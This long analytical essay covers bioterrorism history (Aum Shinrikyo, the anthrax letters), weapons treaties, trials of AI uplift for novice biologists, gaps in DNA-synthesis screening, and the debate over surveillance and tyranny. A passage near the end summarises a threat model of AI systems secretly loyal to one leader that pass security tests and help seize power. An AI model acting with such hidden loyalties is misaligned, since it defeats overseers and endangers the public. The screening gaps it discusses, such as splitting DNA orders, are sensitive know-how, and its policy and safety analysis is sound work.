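Aum Shinrikyo began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that an apocalypse was coming, then that only his followers would survive it, and finally that they should start it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, led a team that interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarizes their findings. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and its weapons staff included a doctor and a man who had done doctoral work in virology.

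Some of the cult's projects were fantasies. Members travelled to Serbia to study Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Its biological work was more serious. In 1990, after a humiliating defeat in parliamentary elections, members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. In 1993 they tried anthrax. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, including the members who accidentally exposed themselves.

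The cult most likely failed because it never had a dangerous strain of either germ. Its anthrax was a strain used in vaccines. Bleek thinks it would probably have failed even with dangerous strains, because it was also bad at growing and spreading germs. The cult had avoided the collections that supply legitimate laboratories, presumably because the police could have traced an order after an attack. Ordinary record-keeping may therefore have helped to defeat it.

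Chemistry suited the cult better than biology. Danzig said when presenting his team's findings that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). On 20 March 1995 members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, puts the toll at 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. An earlier release in Matsumoto had killed eight.

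Aum weakens one earlier reassurance, that everyone in a group would have to share the wish to destroy the world. Members of the inner circle carried out the attacks, but other people staffed the weapons facilities, probably often without knowing what the facilities were for. The inner circle had also committed murders together, which made it hard for any of them to leave. Bleek sees little sign that moral inhibitions held the inner circle back.

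The police had several chances to stop the cult. In 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, which interrupted the programme until 1992, although the police knew nothing about it. In 1993 neighbours of a cult building complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling from the air. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo attack. Because the plot was so long and so visible, laboratory tests and a murder investigation would probably have been enough to stop it without Bostrom's Panopticon.

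*CBRN Annotated Bib*, a guide to the literature on terrorism with unconventional weapons, notes that people on both sides of the debate cite Aum. Aum's case shows that money and scientists do not guarantee success, but many of the group's mistakes came from impatience, and a more careful group might not repeat them.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. In 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's biodefence laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland, as the only culprit. He had killed himself that July, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

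The FBI had used genetic markers to link the spores to a flask in Ivins's care. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, criticized the FBI's statistical methods in 2014. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores without anyone noticing. The FBI answered that it had other evidence, including his unusual hours alone in the laboratory at night.

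The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If it is right, the deadliest private germ attack on record depended on a government, which had given him his training, equipment and anthrax. Licensing would not have stopped him, because he would have qualified for a licence. The United States responded to the letters by tightening its checks on staff and spending far more on biodefence. The new laboratories may well have saved lives, but they also gave more people the kind of access Ivins had.

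### Two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its own programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, thousands of times as many as Aum's inner circle. Many of them worked for Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme's work covered anthrax and contagious diseases, including plague and smallpox.

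In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, 13 times as many as the American letters. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious but had no right under the treaty to send inspectors. They learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. He gave them information that the treaty had given them no means of getting. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. After it collapsed, Western governments worried that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills, so they paid for civilian research to keep them busy. No known terrorist attack has involved any of these scientists.

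The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectors. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support office in Geneva. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for it, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets.

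Biological weapons programmes are harder to inspect than chemical ones. A chemical arsenal weighs many tonnes, so inspectors can count it, whereas a biological arsenal can start from a vial, and much of the equipment also makes vaccines. UN inspectors in Iraq still uncovered a secret biological programme in the 1990s, partly by finding purchases that no civilian use could explain. However, they had far wider powers than most governments would accept in their own countries.

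The chemical treaty has also been violated. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up the stocks it declared. International investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017. Inspection had provided the evidence, but Russia protected Syria with its Security Council veto, the kind of veto Baruch had tried to rule out in 1946.

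### What written instructions leave out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that skill is harder to acquire than germs or information. Much of that skill is tacit, like the casting and machining skills that bomb-makers need. Living things vary, and a culture can fail for reasons that no manual mentions, though an experienced worker may see at a glance that something is wrong.

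She finds the same difficulty in government programmes and in Aum's. Soviet plants that took over a process could not simply follow the written procedure and needed people who had already done the work to come and adapt it. A team holds some of this knowledge collectively, so it fades when the team breaks up. Secrecy makes the work harder by restricting what people can teach one another, so plotters who keep secrets for fear of the police hinder their own plot even if the police never find it.

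Others think this barrier is weakening. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which many people can learn. Kallenborn and Ackerman point to an international competition in which hundreds of student teams, some from secondary schools, do genetic engineering that only experienced professionals could have done several years earlier. Robots and contract laboratories may eventually do the lab work for customers who have no laboratory experience.

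AI models could replace some of the advice beginners would otherwise get from colleagues. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the best model in one test answered 43.8 per cent of specialized troubleshooting questions correctly, compared with 22.1 per cent for virologists working in their own fields. It suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. If so, AI would increase the number of people able to cause serious harm among students and technicians before it did so among the general public.

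AI could also help professionals. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) claims that its model GPT-5 made a standard laboratory procedure 79 times more efficient. OpenAI is reporting on its own product, and the result does not show that a novice could have done the work. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who says that AI amplifies existing expertise rather than removing the need for it. The article also reports that the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases of researchers trying to use its model for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments, so the requests do not prove bad intentions.

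### Can AI help a novice in the laboratory?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test so far, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. They received goals and safety training but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet without AI. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off.

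| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. But the group with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner and tended to get further through the other tasks. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching somebody work may convey tacit knowledge better than text does.

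Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, made it more than two and a half times as high, or had any effect in between. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned, but that comparison had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks.

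The result still surprised forecasters and specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 of them to predict it. Their median guess was that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists guessed 40 per cent, the least accurate guess of any group. After seeing the results, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. A major outbreak meant one that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

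The trial cannot show what later models can do. In an account published by METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, one of the researchers noted that four new leading models appeared during the trial. He added that it tested only novices, not experts designing something new. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. However, they also made the task easier than a real attack by supplying the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

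*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) suggests that inexperience was not the only obstacle. It draws on participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting materials for a core task that involved assembling DNA. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice. If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who choose correctly may also be better at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes, and they expect that future trials may find a larger effect.

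Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. We would expect this contrast with the laboratory trial if AI helps most with knowledge that people can write down.

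There seems to be no published laboratory trial of the models of 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory studies besides the one by Hong and colleagues, with only eight and ten participants. The newest trial, described in the AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), tested only planning. Reflection gave novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either its own model or a rival's, and concluded that neither model gave material help. The trial cannot establish that, because it was small and its result was not statistically significant. It also compared two AI models, so it does not show how the novices would have done without AI. Reflection says that laboratory trials are under way.

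### Checking orders for DNA

Many laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. Someone who wanted to build a virus from its published sequence would probably need to do the same, which makes the suppliers a chokepoint, as uranium enrichment is for nuclear weapons. A careful supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. A specialist examines suspicious orders before the company makes the DNA. Screening needs institutions as well as technology, because the software only helps if companies use it. Many large suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since 2009.

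AI has already exposed a weakness in screening software. In a 2025 study in *Science*, researchers led by Microsoft used AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. The software missed many of the variants because they looked different from the originals, although computer models predicted that some would still work. The researchers told the software's developers before publishing and helped them fix it. The updated programs detected about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. Nobody made the variants, so the number of harmful ones is unknown. The researchers also placed the riskiest data with an organization that decides who may see it.

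With a 3 per cent gap in screening, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would have about a 46 per cent chance of getting at least one order through. But about 19 of the attempts would trigger an alarm, and a company that checks identities would know whom to report. Screening is therefore far stronger when suppliers share their warnings than when each one only refuses the order.

American policy changed on 5 November 2026. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, explains that federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders and verify customers. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days. Biosecurity specialists welcomed them but named several gaps:

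- Very short sequences are exempt, so Kevin Esvelt fears that somebody could divide an order among several companies.
- The rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy them back but does not require it.
- People can alter organisms without ordering long pieces of DNA.
- The agency responsible for the rules has not received enough money to enforce them.

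The U.S. DNA screening policy also leaves out anyone without federal funding, which presumably includes most potential attackers. Many suppliers may screen all their customers rather than run two systems, but they don't have to. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says Congress could close this gap by passing legislation that has already been drafted.

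In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and member governments must approve. Britain's October 2024 guidance asks suppliers to screen but does not require it. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign companies will want to sell to American laboratories. That would work for companies that need the American market, but not for a company that hopes to profit by serving customers others reject.

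Full coverage may be impossible, so some advocates want to hide the gaps from attackers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. It calls for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, and 90 per cent to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those recognized a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72 per cent of the time, but one who knew which companies did not screen could avoid detection every time. Monrad and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to be vague about which suppliers do not screen, although this secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge whether screening works.

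### Does a low toll predict a low risk?

After the Tokyo attack and other alarms, several senior American figures predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back at these predictions some 25 years after Aum was active, when the deadline had long passed without an attack on the scale they feared. This is evidence against the view that such attacks were easy in the 1990s. People who want to kill have mostly kept using guns and bombs, which suggests that they find biological weapons difficult or unattractive.

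The past death toll is a poor guide to future deaths, however, because one extreme event can kill more people than all earlier ones combined. Suppose that the chance of a private attack killing 50 million people, about as many as the influenza pandemic of 1918, had been 1 per cent a year since the biological treaty came into force. That would be an average of 500,000 deaths a year. Yet, as with nuclear war, decades could easily pass without such an attack. The chance of none in the 51 years to 2026 would have been 60 per cent.

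The record of past attacks may also omit the most dangerous people. Someone who wants humanity to die out has no reason to carry out a small attack, such as poisoning a salad bar, so they would not appear in the statistics until they had a weapon that might work. And the record comes from a time when fewer people had the necessary skills and none had capable AI.

These points show only that the risk could be high, and one could say the same of any disaster that has never happened. The reasons past attacks failed are more useful than the death tolls, because people can check whether those reasons still apply. Aum had trouble getting dangerous germs, growing them and spreading them. DNA synthesis is another way to obtain a germ, which screening is meant to block. AI and automation may make germs easier to grow. An attacker with a contagious germ would not need to expose a whole city, since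 infected people would spread it. The three obstacles that stopped a rich cult in 1993 may therefore give much less protection in future, unless screening and the pandemic defences described earlier also improve.

The toll also looks low only because it leaves out accidents. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, and many scientists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. By one common estimate, it killed about 700,000 people, 140,000 times as many as the anthrax letters. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident. If it did, that accident killed millions of times as many people as all known private germ attacks of the past half-century combined.

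## Whether strong institutions would be more dangerous than the people they restrain

Governments have killed far more people with gas and germs than private attackers have, and they built every nuclear weapon. Making them stronger for safety might increase the danger. A police force powerful enough to stop every mass murderer could also suppress any rebellion. If a world authority disarmed all the states and then became a tyranny, no state would have the weapons to resist it.

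### Who has done the killing

In the best-known count, *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. He later raised the total to 262 million for the whole century, mainly by adding 38 million deaths in the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962 and about 50 million under colonial rule. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says that totalitarian governments alone killed more than 100 million civilians.

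The usual source of data on terrorism is the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compiled from news reports. Ordinary murder kills many more people than terrorism. If today's murder rate of about six per 100,000 people a year had applied throughout the twentieth century, when the population averaged about three billion, murderers would have killed some 18 million people.

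| Killing | Period | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| By governments, outside battle (Rummel's first estimate) | 1900–1987 | 169 million |
| By governments, outside battle (Rummel's later estimate) | 20th century | 262 million |
| By totalitarian governments, civilians only (Caplan) | 20th century | Over 100 million |
| By terrorists, including attackers who died | 1970–2017 | About 410,000 |
| By ordinary murderers, at today's rate | 20th century | About 18 million |

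All these figures are disputed. Rummel relied on other people's estimates, which vary widely, and historians disagree about whether the famine in China counts as murder. Mao's policies caused it, and officials went on taking grain from starving villages, but it is less clear that they meant people to die. *The Black Book of Communism* (1997) put the victims of communist governments at close to 100 million, and two of its contributors accused its editor of inflating the total. The terrorism figures include attacks by groups such as Islamic State, which governed millions of people for a time and so was hardly a private organization.

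Even if Rummel's first estimate is twice the true number, governments still killed over 100 times as many people a year as terrorists did.

The comparison leaves out the killing that governments prevent. Historians estimate that murder rates in western Europe fell from perhaps 30 per 100,000 in the late Middle Ages to about one in the twentieth century, and many attribute part of the decline to courts and police. If the whole world had kept the medieval rate, the twentieth century would have had about 720,000 more murders a year, more than a third of the yearly killing in Rummel's first estimate.

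The record also doesn't cover the weapons Huemer is worried about, because private people have never had them. It is still good evidence that a government with too much power can be extremely dangerous. A few dictatorships caused most of the deaths Rummel counted, so the danger depends largely on whether a government strong enough to prevent catastrophe would become a dictatorship, and whether anyone could then remove it.

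### Why a world tyranny might last

The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. In a post for Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether that was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck. In his chapter, he suggests that luck played a large part. Hitler lost a war he did not have to start, and his generals had wanted a less aggressive policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions starved.

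Caplan thinks the Soviet and Chinese systems softened because their later leaders no longer wanted to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let farmers work largely for themselves. Senior officials knew that people in freer countries were richer and happier, which made it hard to keep believing in their own system.

A dictatorship can keep such knowledge out by isolating itself, as North Korea has. But it then learns little from other countries, falls behind them, and may become weak enough for them to overthrow. Under a totalitarian world government, people would have no freer country to envy, and the government would have no rival to fear. It could let science and the economy stagnate, which might even make its rule more secure.

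Caplan doubts that watching the public more closely would make a regime like the Soviet Union last longer, because after Stalin it kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The danger to such a regime comes from officials who hide their doubts until they reach the top. He suggests that brain scans or genetic tests might one day expose them, that drugs might make people docile, and that a dictator whose life doctors could extend indefinitely would not need a successor. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, the worldwide surveillance system described earlier, might expose some of these officials even without such tests, because it would record what they say in private.

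A tyranny that nobody could end would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one, because humanity would lose most of what it might have become. Bostrom points out that such a government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries never decreases, and rises to 25 per cent if they merge into one. The chance of an existential catastrophe is presumably lower, because a regime could last 1,000 years without being permanent. He offers these numbers to make his opinion clear, not as measurements.

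Stable totalitarianism would be difficult to establish, and no totalitarian state has come close. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

Caplan expects that world government, if it comes, will begin democratically. Countries might gradually merge, as Europe's have partly done, or give more and more power to an agency that handles a global problem. In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan answered that a democracy could still decay, and that no free country would then remain outside it. He particularly fears that exaggerated warnings of doom will persuade people to unite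 the world.

### Which premises the critics reject

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in an online essay, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018). A draft of Bostrom's paper left out nearly all the drawbacks of stronger government on the grounds that people already knew them. Hanson rejects that premise and argues that scholars who look for new reasons to want more government in the future should also look for new dangers in it.

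He also doubts that small groups are becoming deadlier, because he has never seen a data series that shows it. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also cites Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had looked for a trend in the damage small groups can do and found no strong one. A 2003 attack in Daegu, South Korea, gives this view some support. A man with a container of flammable liquid killed 192 people on the underground, and fire is an old weapon. But crowded underground trains are new, and Bostrom's argument does not need a steady trend, because one discovery like "easy nukes" would be enough and could not be predicted from past data.

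Hanson worries more generally that extreme cases lead to bad laws. Equally unlikely disasters can justify either more government or less, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. He would rather make governments better at their work, so that people get the benefits of a strong state with fewer of the harms.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok denies that a world government able to prevent catastrophe would use its power for that purpose. Governments could already stop subsidizing fossil fuels, for example, but many continue because the subsidies please influential groups. A world government would need above all to stay in power, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, hold back inventions that might create rivals, and develop the deadliest weapons for itself. Any argument that considers only what a government could do, and not what it would do, therefore has a serious gap. Rulers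 would at least have a selfish reason to prevent extinction, since they would die too, but they might tolerate a disaster that killed only other people.

Tabarrok also denies that general protection requires surveillance. He expects almost every dangerous invention to have an antidote, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus. He therefore wants more people to do research, and to do it faster, so that the antidote more often arrives before or with the weapon.

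Doing more research at once helps less than he suggests. Suppose 100 inventions arrive in random order, and one is a weapon and another is its antidote. If they arrive one at a time, the weapon comes first half the time. If they arrive in batches of ten, the weapon and antidote have only a 9 per cent chance of being in the same batch, so the weapon still comes first about 45 per cent of the time. Faster research brings a late antidote sooner, but factories and clinics still need time to make and deliver it.

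Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, reject the premise that dangerous technologies are bound to arrive. If people can stop developing them, humanity does not have to choose between accepting the danger and watching everyone. Cremer and Kemp point out that the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and that a 1976 treaty against such methods seems to have curtailed further research. The example is weak because changing the weather was never a very useful weapon, and governments most easily give up what they hardly need. A ban would also need enforcement, which again raises the question of how closely to watch people.

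Cremer and Kemp's other arguments concern how governments act when frightened. They use the term "Stomp Reflex" for the habit of answering a threat with emergency powers that protect those in charge and outlast the emergency. They cite a study that found more deaths in natural disasters where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. The link may not be causal, because governments may also use these powers more when a disaster is going badly in ways the researchers did not measure. Their clearer example is nuclear weapons, where fear of a sudden attack led the United States to let the president alone order a strike.

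Cremer and Kemp also doubt that surveillance would work. They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, though the Panopticon would watch people far more closely than any American agency does. More importantly, the armed forces, powerful states and large technology companies that would run the surveillance often create the dangers themselves. The Soviet Union watched its citizens closely while it ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

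### Replies to the critics

Bostrom offers no overall verdict on surveillance and preventive policing, so Cremer and Kemp overstate his position when they call them his "preferred solution". The published version of his paper lists several drawbacks that Hanson wanted him to consider. Despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, an intolerant majority could impose its views on everyone, and people who knew everything was recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure, and its officials would be even more remote from ordinary people than national officials are.

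Bostrom nevertheless gives a reason why building a surveillance system might make tyranny less likely. If nobody builds a careful one in calm times, frightened governments may build a worse one after a disaster. The strength of this argument depends on how likely the disaster is, because if it never comes, the careful system will have created a danger without preventing a worse one.

Despite the title of *The Case for Tyranny*, Huemer says that he is arguing only for "a pretty intrusive state", and that there is no interesting case for concentration camps or for banning criticism of the government. He answers people who fear the state more than the terrorist by saying that the danger from states does not remove the danger from individuals. That is true, but the danger from individuals doesn't make a powerful state any safer either, so the two dangers have to be compared.

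### A simple comparison

Suppose a surveillance state lowers the chance of extinction by *a* and adds a chance *b* of permanent tyranny. Let *v* be how bad that tyranny would be compared with extinction, so that *v* = 1 means equally bad. If nothing else matters, the system is worth having only if

**a > b × v**

The table shows how many percentage points of extinction risk the system would have to remove.

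| Added chance of permanent tyranny | v = 0.1 | v = 0.5 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a roughly one in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. If every such catastrophe meant extinction and surveillance prevented nine-tenths of them, *a* would be three percentage points, and the system would be worth having in seven of the table's twelve cases. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can check estimates like Ord's. The other two numbers are no easier to check.

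People also disagree about *v* for reasons that no evidence could settle. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, which would make *v* greater than one. A regime that kept its people comfortable but powerless would be much less bad for them, but someone who cares mainly about what humanity might achieve could still consider it nearly as bad as extinction.

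Caplan and Huemer probably differ most about *a*. Huemer thinks that without a strong state somebody will eventually destroy everything, so for him *a* could be close to 100 percentage points. Even a large risk of tyranny would then be worth taking, unless tyranny were worse than extinction. Caplan wrote in a post for Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause, and that it was unclear whether any of the others threatened people more than air travel did. If *a* is that small, almost any added chance of tyranny is too much.

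The difference between Caplan's 25 per cent for a united world and his 0.1 per cent for a world that stays divided may overstate *b*, since a tyrant might unite the world by conquering it. The difference is about 25 percentage points. If unification caused all of it, and tyranny and extinction were equally bad, a world government would have to remove at least that much extinction risk.

The comparison also treats every catastrophe as extinction. Bostrom sets a lower threshold, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, and a civilization might recover from that. If *w* is how bad the prevented disasters would be compared with extinction, the test becomes *a* × *w* > *b* × *v*. Someone who counted only deaths among people now alive might set *w* at 0.15 for a disaster at that threshold. Eliminating a three per cent chance of such a disaster would then justify less than half a percentage point of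 added risk of a tyranny as bad as extinction.

Finally, there are options between the Panopticon and doing nothing, and the better they work, the harder the Panopticon is to justify. Suppose DNA screening, clean air and vaccines could remove two of the three percentage points of risk with almost no added risk of tyranny. The Panopticon could then remove only one more, so with *v* = 1 it would be justified only if it added no more than a 1 per cent chance of tyranny.

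### Restraining those in charge

Designers of a surveillance system can try to reduce *b*, for example by dividing the power to use the system, as in Bostrom's proposal for one that works only if several independent bodies agree. Suppose a single body controls the system, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a faction takes over that body permanently. The chance of a takeover within 50 years is about 39 per cent. If three bodies must agree and each faces the same risk independently, the chance that all three are taken over within 50 years is about 6 per cent.

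Dividing power makes it harder to act against real threats. If each body wrongly refused to act against 5 per cent of them, the three together would block action against 14 per cent. The bodies' independence is also hard to preserve, because one party could win control of all three in an election, or an army could seize them on the same day.

Huemer's proposal to monitor the officials themselves could backfire if the wrong person controlled the recordings. A dictator who could listen to every official's conversations could find the secret sceptics who, on Caplan's account, eventually ended or softened earlier regimes. Monitoring officials restrains a government only if courts, opposition parties or the public can see the results, and if the government cannot dismiss them for objecting.

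A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020. A sunset clause can therefore end surveillance powers, but a dangerous technology would still exist on the renewal date, so the argument for keeping the system that guards against it would be as strong as before.

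Systems that reveal only threats offer better protection against abuse if their equipment can do nothing else. A program that compares DNA orders with dangerous sequences does not record anyone's political views, so a dictator who captured it would gain little. But if everybody wore a camera whose software looked only for weapons, whoever controlled the updates could later make it look for political meetings. Encryption would not prevent this if the people who held the keys also wrote the updates.

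Cremer and Kemp would put proposals for reducing risk before assemblies of ordinary citizens and wait for their approval. They argue that the public is often more cautious than its government about war and dangerous technology, and that voters will not accept disasters that might kill them. Requiring that approval could stop leaders from using a vague threat to take more power. Consulting the public is harder when the threat has to stay secret, as with "easy nukes".

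Readers of Caplan's 2005 Econlib post argued about whether a constitution could restrain a world government. One thought a planned federation would be fairly safe, because it would have no army for a despot to take over and no foreign enemy for him to use as an excuse. Another replied that governments already ignore their constitutions and would do so more readily if their people had nowhere else to go. The federation would also need armed police, and a police force strong enough to disarm every country would effectively be an army.

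### AI and the need for cooperation

A tyrant has always needed many people to obey him, whatever the constitution says. When hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, they at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases, according to a source that Bostrom cites. The coup still collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers and commanders would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament. If a coup needs 20 commanders and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is about 1 per cent.

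*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection even in established democracies. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The leader of a company could secretly make AI systems loyal to himself, and those systems might pass every security test and be running an army by the time he used them. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, break into computers or design weapons.

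The Panopticon would be exposed to this danger because it would be cheap only if software did most of the watching. A government that gave monstrous orders to millions of human officers would risk leaks, strikes and mutiny. Automation would remove most of the people who could refuse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies and governments to adopt rules against using AI to seize power, and to build AI systems that follow them no matter who gives the orders. They also want outside auditors to look for secret loyalties, and governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that no one person controls all of it. An AI system that reliably refused to help with a coup might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But people would have to give it that rule before anyone took power, and be able to check that nobody had secretly removed it.

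They also recommend that companies share their most capable systems with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access. This conflicts with the aim of limiting dangerous tools to as few people as possible. Sharing the systems with ten accountable organizations would make a coup much harder and add little risk of a private attack, but giving them to everyone would bring back the risk of private attacks that the strong state was supposed to prevent.

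## What became of private access to dangerous tools

Most dangerous tools end up neither with everybody nor with a few accountable organizations. If societies let people own a tool while it was fairly harmless and withdrew it once it became dangerous enough, the number of people with access would fall as the danger rose, and Huemer's argument would lose its force. Explosives, automatic firearms, airliners, encryption and small drones are test cases for whether this happens, because private people had some access to each before governments tried to restrict it. Nuclear material is not a test case because governments never let the public have it.

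### How lethal tools reach violent groups

In *Power to the People* (2020), Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies terrorism, traces how such tools spread, from dynamite to artificial intelligence. She distinguishes closed from open technological revolutions. In a closed one, "social, political, or economic forces" restrict access to the new technology, according to a review of the book in Small Wars Journal. Much twentieth-century military research was closed because governments paid for it and kept the results. In an open revolution, companies sell to anyone, and customers find uses that the inventor never considered.

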